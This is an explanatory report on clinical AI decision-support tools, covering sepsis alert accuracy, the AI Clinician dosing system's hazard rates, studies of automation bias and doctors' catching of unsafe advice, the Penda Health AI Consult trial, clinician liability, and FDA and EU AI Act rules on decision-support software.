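The revised model seems to depend much less on what clinicians already suspect. When the researchers counted only predictions made before an order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The lead times are less impressive than they look, because they include only cases in which the alert came before the clinician acted and leave out the 40% of cases that the alert missed.

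The model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour. At Michigan, the researchers excluded 30% of sepsis cases because sepsis began in that hour, before a count was available. The alert identified 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the total.

False alarms are still common. Over a whole stay, staff would have to evaluate four to eight patients to find one with sepsis. To find one who would develop it within 12 hours, they would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make the remaining ones more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found a similar burden at a cut-off of 25, with about six false alerts for each true one.

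Staff at all four sites were already acting on the revised model's alerts, which could have made it look more accurate. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that sepsis rates did not change after the revised model was introduced. That makes a large effect less likely, although the original model's alerts could already have influenced the earlier rates.

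### What a decision curve from past records leaves out

The first Michigan study gives enough information for a rough correction to its net benefit. This assumes that an alert helps only when the patient has sepsis and has not received timely antibiotics, as in 183 stays. It also assumes that alerts for the other 660 patients with sepsis bring no benefit and take up no time. Of the remaining 6,311 alerts, 183 (2.9%) are useful.

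Responding to alerts would therefore improve on current care only at thresholds below 2.9%, compared with 12.1% on the ordinary decision curve. A hospital would have to be willing to check about 34 patients to find one whom the alert could help. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit falls from 0.0042 to −0.013. These estimates may be too pessimistic, since an alert could speed up treatment that was already fairly prompt, or too optimistic, since some of the 183 alerts could have come too late.

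No such correction can show how staff would respond to the alerts or which other patients would wait while staff responded. Researchers also cannot use past records to learn what would have happened to the same patient under different treatment, unless they make strong assumptions about why doctors treated some people and not others.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomise caregivers, as the first Utrecht trial did for nausea. For sepsis, a hospital could randomise wards and count all deaths, whether or not anyone had ordered a blood culture for the patient.

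Such trials become harder once hospitals rely on alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both Epic models without showing staff the results, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Organisations that still use the original model could at least introduce the revised one in a random order. That would show whether the new alert saves more lives than the old one, though not whether either is better than no alert.

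## Software that recommends treatment, and how its safety is argued

A sepsis alert prompts staff to check a patient and leaves the treatment to them. Other software also recommends a treatment. Patients with severe sepsis need intravenous fluids and often a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of either can deprive the organs of blood, and too much can damage them. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality from septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, at over 40%, yet doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

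The AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. This is an extreme form of directive use, because the doctor sees the doses but no predicted risk.

### A dose in place of a probability

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns to make a series of decisions that maximise a total reward. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) explain that the software learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. Its developers divided the patients' conditions into 750 states and their treatment into four-hour blocks. For each block, the software picks one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

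The reward is positive if the patient is alive 90 days after entering intensive care and negative if not. The software uses the records to estimate the eventual reward of each combination of doses in each state, and it recommends the combination with the highest estimate. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors saw the two doses without a range or any measure of confidence.

A urologist who sees a 14% risk of cancer can compare it with a threshold of 10% or 20%, but a doctor who sees only two recommended doses has no such number to weigh, because the developers weighed the outcomes when they chose the reward the software maximises. If the reward counts only survival at 90 days, a patient who leaves hospital with badly damaged kidneys scores the same as one who recovers fully. A doctor or patient who disagrees with that cannot adjust for it. They also cannot tell whether the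 second-best combination of doses was almost as good or far worse.

Recommended doses are also harder to check than predicted risks. Researchers can check a predicted risk by waiting to see whether the event happens, but records show only what happened on the dose the patient received. In *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) add that sepsis has no agreed best treatment to compare recommendations against. The software cannot safely try out doses on patients, and a single early decision may affect the outcome weeks later.

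### Four dangerous decisions

Doctors can agree that some doses are dangerous even if nobody knows the best dose. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, two of underdosing and two of overdosing. They then used a large American database of intensive-care records to count how often doctors had made these decisions.

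| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Share in which doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure of 55 or less and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

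Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Pressure in the central veins is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

Doctors took one of the hazardous decisions at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points in the records, or 2.2%. The counts for the separate hazards add up to exactly 1,000 more than this total, because of overlap or perhaps an error. The AI Clinician would have recommended a hazardous decision at 20,079 points. It did better than the doctors on three hazards, while on the one listed third in the table the difference could have been due to chance.

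Festor and colleagues then retrained the software with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which they set by trial and error. The retrained version made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12% fewer than the doctors' hazardous decisions and about 6% fewer than the original software's. It chose low doses of vasopressor more often, probably to correct low blood pressure that doctors had left untreated.

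This is a modest improvement, and hazardous doses still made up 1.9% of the recommendations. A penalty discourages a decision but does not forbid it. The developers could instead block all four decisions, but a few patients need them. After some brain haemorrhages, for example, doctors deliberately keep blood pressure abnormally high.

The same problem weakens the comparison with doctors. Low blood pressure went untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, so their doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. Some patients near the end of life also remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. Part of the doctors' 54% was therefore probably good care. Software trained on these records may have learned incorrectly from that care.

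Festor and colleagues did not test whether patients fared worse after a hazardous decision. They counted the retrained system's decisions in the data used to train it, so the 12% may not hold in a new hospital. The definitions also required choosing a threshold, since doctors have no agreed cut-off for low blood pressure. The researchers sensibly repeated the comparison between the original system and the doctors across a range of cut-offs.

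### What a safety case has to claim

Engineers in industries where failures can kill often present evidence of safety in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case must explain why test results and good practices show that the system is safe enough, not just list them. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review.

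*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims and arguments used in safety cases, including claims that hold only under stated constraints and arguments that compare a system with a baseline. The hazard counts for the AI Clinician support a comparative argument that it recommends dangerous doses no more often than doctors give them. That claim would need a constraint excluding patients for whom nobody has properly tested the system. Festor and colleagues mention giving fluid to people with heart failure as a hazard they had not yet covered.

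The claim a safety case must make depends on how the hospital uses the software. In assistive use, the software can harm a patient only through a clinician's decision, so the claim must cover the software and the clinician together. For example, a hospital might claim that doctors who see the predictions make dangerous decisions no more often than doctors who do not. The model's accuracy figures cannot establish this. In *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, Habli, Sujan and Lawton likewise ask for evidence of clinical safety beyond general performance metrics.

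If the software controls a drug pump, there may be no clinician to catch a mistake. The safety case must show how often the software itself would choose a dangerous dose, which patients it may treat, and when it must stop and call for help. Hazard counts are the right kind of evidence for this, though a rate of 1.9% would be hard to defend.

If a doctor can overrule the software's advice, the safety argument needs evidence of both how often the software recommends an unsafe dose and how often doctors fail to stop it, because the number of unsafe doses that reach patients depends on both.

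Festor and colleagues (2021) describe five levels of autonomy, from no software (level 0) to software that acts with no human backup (level 4). At level 1, the software suggests a dose and the doctor decides. They consider the requirements at this level quite low, because a fault should have little effect on the doctor's decision. That is a prediction about doctors' behaviour, which members of the same group have since tested.

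### Whether intensive-care doctors stop unsafe doses

Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors written cases on a computer and asked them to prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses. Each doctor saw 16 cases, some with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with the AI Clinician's recommendation, and some with that recommendation plus a simple explanation. The explanation listed the patient data that had influenced the software most.

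The recommendation changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice. Adding the explanation did not make the advice more persuasive, as the average change was then 85. When asked to rate how likely they were to use such a system from 1 to 5, trainees averaged 2.55 and senior doctors 2.16. Advice can evidently change the prescriptions of doctors who say they are unlikely to use it, which counts against the assumption that faults at level 1 hardly matter.

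The experiment could not show whether the doctors would resist bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested this in a mock ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each assessed six patients and chose doses before seeing advice presented as the software's. The researchers had written the advice, and for two patients it was dangerously high or low. They asked each doctor whether they would stop the advised dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

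Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe doses in the paper's abstract includes cases in which the doctor only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Junior doctors asked for a senior opinion more often than senior doctors did (70% against 28%), so a hospital that relies on junior doctors to catch errors needs a senior doctor available.

If 19 of every 1,000 recommendations from the retrained AI Clinician are unsafe, these percentages roughly imply that doctors would stop 16 of the 19 and let three through. They would also stop about 284 of the 981 safe recommendations, or about 18 for each unsafe one they stopped. Stopping a safe dose may do no harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good, but it removes much of the benefit that would justify the software.

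Doctors on real wards could miss more unsafe doses than those in the simulation did. The simulation's unsafe doses were extreme and made up a third of the advice, so doctors had reason to stay alert. They were under no time pressure, and because they had chosen their own dose first, they could easily see how far the advice differed from it. However, they knew that nobody had yet tested the software on current patients, which may have made them stop more of the safe doses.

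Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the doctors, showed that those doctors looked at the software's screen more when its advice was unsafe. But they did not look more at the explanations or return to the patient's chart to find out what was wrong, so explanations seem to be a weak safeguard. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse also tried to persuade the doctor to accept the advice, and two junior doctors gave in.

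### Errors that look plausible

Mammograms are harder to judge than extreme doses, which are easy to recognise. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of mammogram reading by Dratsch and colleagues that found much more automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

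| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the advice was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. A safety case for software that reads mammograms therefore could not be based on the 83% figure from the intensive-care simulation. Doctors' ability to catch errors has to be measured for each task and for the kinds of error the software makes.

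Language models may add to the problem because they can present a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but says that the studies it found had not tested it directly. Some recent trials plant errors in a model's advice to see how doctors respond. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a protocol for measuring automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares doctors given erroneous recommendations with doctors given error-free ones. All the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model.

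This comparison isolates the effect of the errors, but it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because no group worked without a model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests a possible remedy, a prompt meant to make doctors more critical, in a randomised trial with 72 physicians and six written cases.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that included their accuracy without advice as a baseline. According to the paper, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to the odds, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below that baseline.

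Whether advice helps overall then depends on how often it is wrong. Let e be the share of wrong recommendations, G the gain in accuracy from correct advice and L the loss from wrong advice. Advice raises average accuracy when

(1 − e) × G > e × L,

or e < G/(G + L). As an invented example, if correct advice adds 10 percentage points and wrong advice takes away 50, the software must be wrong in fewer than one case in six. This treats all mistakes as equally serious, so a safety case would also have to weigh them by the harm they do.

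Good advice may also fail to help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

Outside the laboratory, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests little copying, but the result would be the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and it does not show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

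### A language model that interrupts, in Nairobi

The largest of these studies took place in ordinary primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) evaluated AI Consult, a tool that sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o at several stages of a visit.

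The clinician first records a history, diagnosis or prescription, which the model then checks. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert marks a serious concern and interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then overrule it.

Penda's team chose when the tool would interrupt by writing instructions for the model, with examples of red, yellow and green cases, rather than setting a numerical threshold. Missing vital signs, for instance, triggered a red alert. The first version interrupted too often, so the team relaxed the standard for incomplete histories, which clinicians could have met only by changing how they wrote their notes too much. Such choices involve a trade-off between missed problems and interruptions, as does choosing the cut-off for a sepsis alert. However, because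 the tool gives a colour instead of a probability, its calibration can't be checked in the way a probability's could.

Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The main results come from March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

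| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. These rates are high, so either the raters were strict or care was poor. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. The raters also judged care from the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better record-keeping.

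Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. How patients feel may also be a poor measure of care, since those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to look for treatment elsewhere. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors work for Penda, so an independent replication would be valuable.

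Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven in the group with the tool and five in the other, including one death in each group. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but in three cases the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, for example to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Raters still found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's last comment on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red.

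The alerts had little effect in the first month. Clinicians with the tool left a serious concern unresolved almost as often as those who could not see the alerts, and their treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that could have been chance. Penda then coached its clinicians and told each of them how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% of visits among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group.

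The Utrecht anaesthetists had likewise changed little when they saw only a predicted risk. In Nairobi, the software improved during the same weeks, so the coaching may not explain all of the change. Still, the coaching complicates the claim that the tool leaves decisions to clinicians. A clinician whose manager counts unresolved red alerts is formally free to overrule the model, but has a reason not to. The coaching would be harmful if the alerts were often wrong, but Penda had reviewed them and considered them generally good.

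### Answerable for errors they cannot detect

Developers often describe such software as only an input to the clinician's decision. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, object that this can leave clinicians to absorb the blame for the software's mistakes, as a heat sink absorbs heat. They imagine software that recommends insulin for diabetes but is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The doctor does not know this and cannot discover it by examining the patient, but may still be liable because the final decision is the doctor's.

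They think English law makes this likely. A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the clinician fell below a reasonable standard. To sue the software company under product liability, the patient must prove a defect in an opaque system, and the 1987 Act may not count software supplied without hardware as a product. The hospital usually pays for its employee's negligence, but only after a finding that the employee was at fault. Doctors share the worry. One British GP wrote "Who will take the blame????" in the survey *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*.

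*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults, as potential jurors, judged a physician less liable for accepting an AI recommendation than for rejecting it, other things being equal. This should reassure doctors who follow the software, but it also gives them a reason to follow it when they have doubts. If a safety case relies on doctors to stop unsafe advice, they would take a legal risk each time they did so.

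The usual reply is that clinicians should have the final say because they have information the software lacks. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid losses that electronic records do not capture, which may lead software to recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much. Other examples are patients with a brain haemorrhage who need high blood pressure and patients who have asked for no further treatment.

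This is a good argument for letting clinicians overrule the software, but it does not show that they should be liable for all its mistakes. A doctor at the bedside can notice that a patient is retaining too much fluid, but not that the insulin software learned from too few patients of one ethnic group. The developer or the hospital could have checked that before anyone used the software. It would be fairer to divide liability according to who could have found the error, and a safety case could help by stating which errors the clinician is expected to catch.

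Lawton and colleagues would rather have software inform the doctor's decision than recommend a treatment that the doctor must either accept or replace. For diabetes, it could show the predicted blood results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and the doctor and patient could discuss which they prefer. Lawton and colleagues accept that the doctor would still be liable for the decision, but think this is more reasonable when the doctor has understood the options and made a real choice.

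This would restore the probabilities that the AI Clinician leaves out. In the 2025 simulation, one of the mock explanations already gave a predicted change in short-term mortality for a change in dose. But if the fault lies in the training data, a doctor cannot detect a wrong prediction any more than a wrong recommendation, so showing the probabilities solves only part of the liability problem. Predicting what each treatment would do is also much harder than predicting what will happen under usual care, as the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma showed.

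Dividing blame also requires a record of what the clinician saw. The patient who died in Penda's AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool had produced several red alerts advising staff to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. But this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and the software did not yet record whether anyone had acknowledged them. The reviewers therefore could not tell whether the clinician saw the alerts.

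## What the law counts as supporting a decision and as making it

Questions of blame arise after software has harmed a patient, but a regulator must first decide whether anyone has to check the software. In the United States, that decision depends largely on whether the software supports a health professional's judgement or replaces it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and American law defines them broadly enough to include software for diagnosis and treatment. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from that definition. The FDA does not review the excluded software as a device, so it does not check whether the software's predictions are well calibrated.

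### The four criteria

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's current guidance, gives the four criteria that software must meet to escape the definition:

1. The input criterion: the software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment, or patterns in those signals.
2. The information criterion: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
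3. The support criterion: it supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The review criterion: it enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

The input and information criteria concern the data. For example, a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it remains a device.

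The FDA recommends that developers meet the review criterion by naming the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and flagging missing data. One of its examples is software that suggests a list of follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, and the developers trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA still considers it a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the suggestions.

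These disclosures would help a urologist judge whether a model suits their own patients. But the FDA does not specifically ask developers to state how they weighed a missed case against an unnecessary treatment, so a doctor could read all the studies behind a recommendation without learning the threshold that produced it.

The guidance explains how the FDA intends to apply the Act, but it is not legally binding. The FDA has changed its position on the support criterion.

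### Why a percentage was a device and a list was not

Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), which is a transcript of the September 2022 version despite its title, shows that the agency first read that criterion narrowly. Software could give a professional a list of options, even a prioritized one, but not a specific output or directive. The FDA counted a risk probability or risk score for a particular disease as a specific output.

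A bare risk score was therefore regulated more strictly than a list. Software that gave a man a 14% risk of high-grade prostate cancer was a device, while software that ranked several treatments for him could go unregulated if it met the other criteria. This almost reverses the distinction between assistive and directive use, because a percentage leaves the doctor to set the threshold for acting, whereas a ranked list already contains advice.

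The FDA's reason was automation bias. The agency thought professionals were more likely to accept a single answer as correct, without considering other information, than to accept an item from a list. That is plausible for a diagnosis or a drug but less so for a percentage, because a urologist who accepts the 14% without question must still decide whether 14% is high. The Utrecht anaesthetists who saw only a predicted risk hardly changed which patients received any preventive treatment.

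A doctor who trusts a badly calibrated percentage can harm patients, which is a reason to check the model's calibration. Asking for a list instead of a percentage doesn't correct poor calibration.

Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports a more practical complaint from critics, that the rule forced developers to build artificial choice into their tools even where guidelines clearly pointed to one best option. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the agency seemed to rely heavily on the plural "recommendations" in the Act, and that many people thought this went further than Congress intended.

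### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Software that gives a single specific output still fails the support criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce its device rules.

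Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another example is software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA deleted its 2022 statement about risk scores without saying that scores can meet the support criterion. At a public briefing in March, an official clarified that software that gives a single risk score and meets the other criteria falls under enforcement discretion "where providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate" (transcript in FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

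The law therefore still treats a score more strictly than a list, although the practical difference is now small. A list that meets the criteria is not legally a device, and the FDA cannot change that by altering its enforcement policy. A score is still a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce its device requirements for it. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency could reverse that choice.

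Some of the new distinctions are subtle. The 2022 guidance listed software that identifies a specific chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results as an example of a device. The 2026 version drops that example. It adds an example of software that meets the support criterion, which shows a professional that a patient belongs to the group for which the FDA has approved such a drug.

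Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes the FDA's recent activity on digital health as a significant shift, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates to this guidance incremental. Both descriptions have some basis in the text, because developers of risk scores and single recommendations gained a good deal, while developers of software for urgent decisions gained almost nothing.

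### Urgent decisions and automation bias

In 2022, software for time-critical decisions failed both the support criterion and the review criterion. Under the 2026 version, urgency no longer counts against software on the support criterion, but it still does on the review criterion, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so a tool for urgent decisions is still a device. Covington reaches the same conclusion.

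The text of 6 January caused some confusion because it still mentioned urgency under the support criterion in at least one place. National Law Review suggested that this might be an oversight. The FDA's correction of 29 January supports that reading, since it deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to make the document consistent with the agency's own update.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the support criterion to the review criterion. It kept the definition and the claim that urgency makes the bias worse, and it still considers how automated the software is. But it removed the claim that people are more likely to accept a single output than an item from a list, which was the main argument for treating risk scores more strictly. The agency still says that a specific output fails the support criterion, but it no longer gives a reason based on how doctors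 behave.

It is unclear how urgent a prediction can be and still qualify for enforcement discretion. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the slides for the March briefing, Faruq and Deoras (2026) contrast two models for predicting death. One estimates the risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, to help doctors and patients plan, and it qualifies. The other predicts death during an operation or hospital stay from nearly continuous measurements, so that staff can respond at once, and it does not. A prediction of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours does not qualify either, but the FDA said at the same briefing that some other predictions of harm within 24 hours might.

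### A biopsy calculator, a sepsis alert and an antibiotic

The table shows how both versions apply to tools like those in the earlier cases, assuming the developers disclose enough to meet the review criterion whenever the decision is not urgent.

| Software for health professionals | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments, not urgent | Not a device | Not a device |
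| Percentage risk of prostate cancer before a biopsy | Device | Device, probably under enforcement discretion |
| One recommended antibiotic, not urgent | Device | Device, under enforcement discretion if no other option is appropriate |
| Sepsis alert | Device | Device |

A biopsy calculator that uses age, family history and a PSA result should meet the input and information criteria, and a man considering a biopsy has time to discuss it. If the software also analysed an MRI scan, it would fail the input criterion and no longer qualify for enforcement discretion.

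It would also lose that benefit if the developers meant patients to use it, because the support criterion covers only software for health professionals. A patient who wants to compare his risk with his own threshold therefore needs a tool that is subject to stricter rules than his urologist's. The stricter rules are reasonable if patients are less able to spot a wrong result, but they fit poorly with the view that the patient should set the threshold.

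If the calculator instead displayed "biopsy" whenever the risk reached 10%, it would be giving a specific directive, and would qualify only if a biopsy were the only clinically appropriate option. Covington complains that the FDA does not explain how developers should judge this. Decision theory suggests checking whether every reasonable risk threshold leads to the same choice. If reasonable thresholds run from 5% to 20%, a man at 12% could appropriately have a biopsy or go without, so software that told his doctor to do a biopsy would not qualify. A man at 40% is above every reasonable threshold, so the same message might qualify. The FDA has not adopted this test, but it would be more precise than the present wording.

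The sepsis alert is one of the FDA's examples, and it is a device in both versions. But software that reminds a doctor about breast screening can fall outside the definition of a device, and the FDA says other alerts can too, if the professional has time to consider the basis for them. People had been unsure whether predicting sepsis counted in the same way as diagnosing it, according to an expert whom MedTech Dive interviewed about the 2022 guidance, and the FDA said that it did.

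As a result, an alert that only sends a nurse to check a patient faces stricter rules than software that recommends an antibiotic. Urgency justifies part of the difference, since the nurse has no time to read a validation study. But the rules take little account of what the professional does next, and a wrong antibiotic can do more harm than an unnecessary bedside check.

Enforcement discretion would not help software like the AI Clinician, whose specific doses for urgent cases would fail both the support and review criteria. The software would also fail the input criterion if its doses depended on patterns in monitoring data.

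### Later developments in 2026

The FDA's page *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) still lists the January guidance as the final version. But on 14 July the agency invited comments on how patient safety is affected by non-device software, which falls outside its oversight and includes some decision support. Mondaq's *Drawing The Device Line* (2026) lists alert fatigue, user training and clinical decision-making among the topics for comment.

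In August, the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the paper's approach would grade a device's risk by how independently the device acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information without direction to taking clinical action autonomously.

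This is much closer to the distinction between assistive and directive use than counting the options on a screen is. It also considers harm, which determines the threshold in decision theory. However, the paper covers only generative AI, and the FDA is accepting comments on it until 19 October.

### Human oversight in the European Union

Under American law, independent review can exempt software from device regulation. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of software that is already regulated. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI that is a medical device is "high-risk" if device law requires an outside body to assess it. European device rules generally require this for software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment, so software can qualify whether it gives a percentage or a recommendation. A very simple formula may still fall outside the Act's definition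 of AI.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Another article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

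These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

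Telling doctors about automation bias may do little to reduce it. Article 14 also sets no rate at which they must catch errors. An experienced radiologist could have the training and authority the Act requires and still accept wrong suggestions about as often as the experienced readers in the mammogram experiment did.

### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

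European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan.

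The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender might be unable to explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Patients can face a similar gap in protection when a hospital buys a proprietary model.

The case was about credit, so its application to medicine is an inference. If a clinic refused a biopsy to almost every man whose calculated risk was below 10%, the calculation might count as the decision under the Court's reasoning, even though a urologist signed each refusal. The argument would be much weaker if urologists regularly departed from the score after talking to the patient. It would also be weak for a sepsis alert that only prompts a bedside check, because the alert probably does not affect the patient significantly enough.

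A hospital may also run the model itself, so there may be no separate company whose score has to count as a decision. The law allows some automated decisions, for example with the person's explicit consent, but sets stricter conditions for those that use health data. A court could therefore find that a medical score was a decision and still rule it lawful.

### Review on paper and in practice

The critics of the 2022 guidance were right about lists of treatment options. Adding a second antibiotic that no sensible doctor would choose does not make the doctor think harder, and it could lead to a mistake. There was also little reason to regulate a published formula for cancer risk more strictly than software that ranks treatments. The 2026 version is better on both points.

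The opposite criticism is that a doctor's ability to review the software protects nobody if the doctor does not review it. The review criterion depends on whether the developer intended to make independent review possible. The FDA says that developers may need to test this with users, but at the March briefing it had no specific recommendations on what such tests should show. The eye-tracking results from the intensive-care simulation suggest that making the basis for a recommendation available is weak evidence that anyone will examine it.

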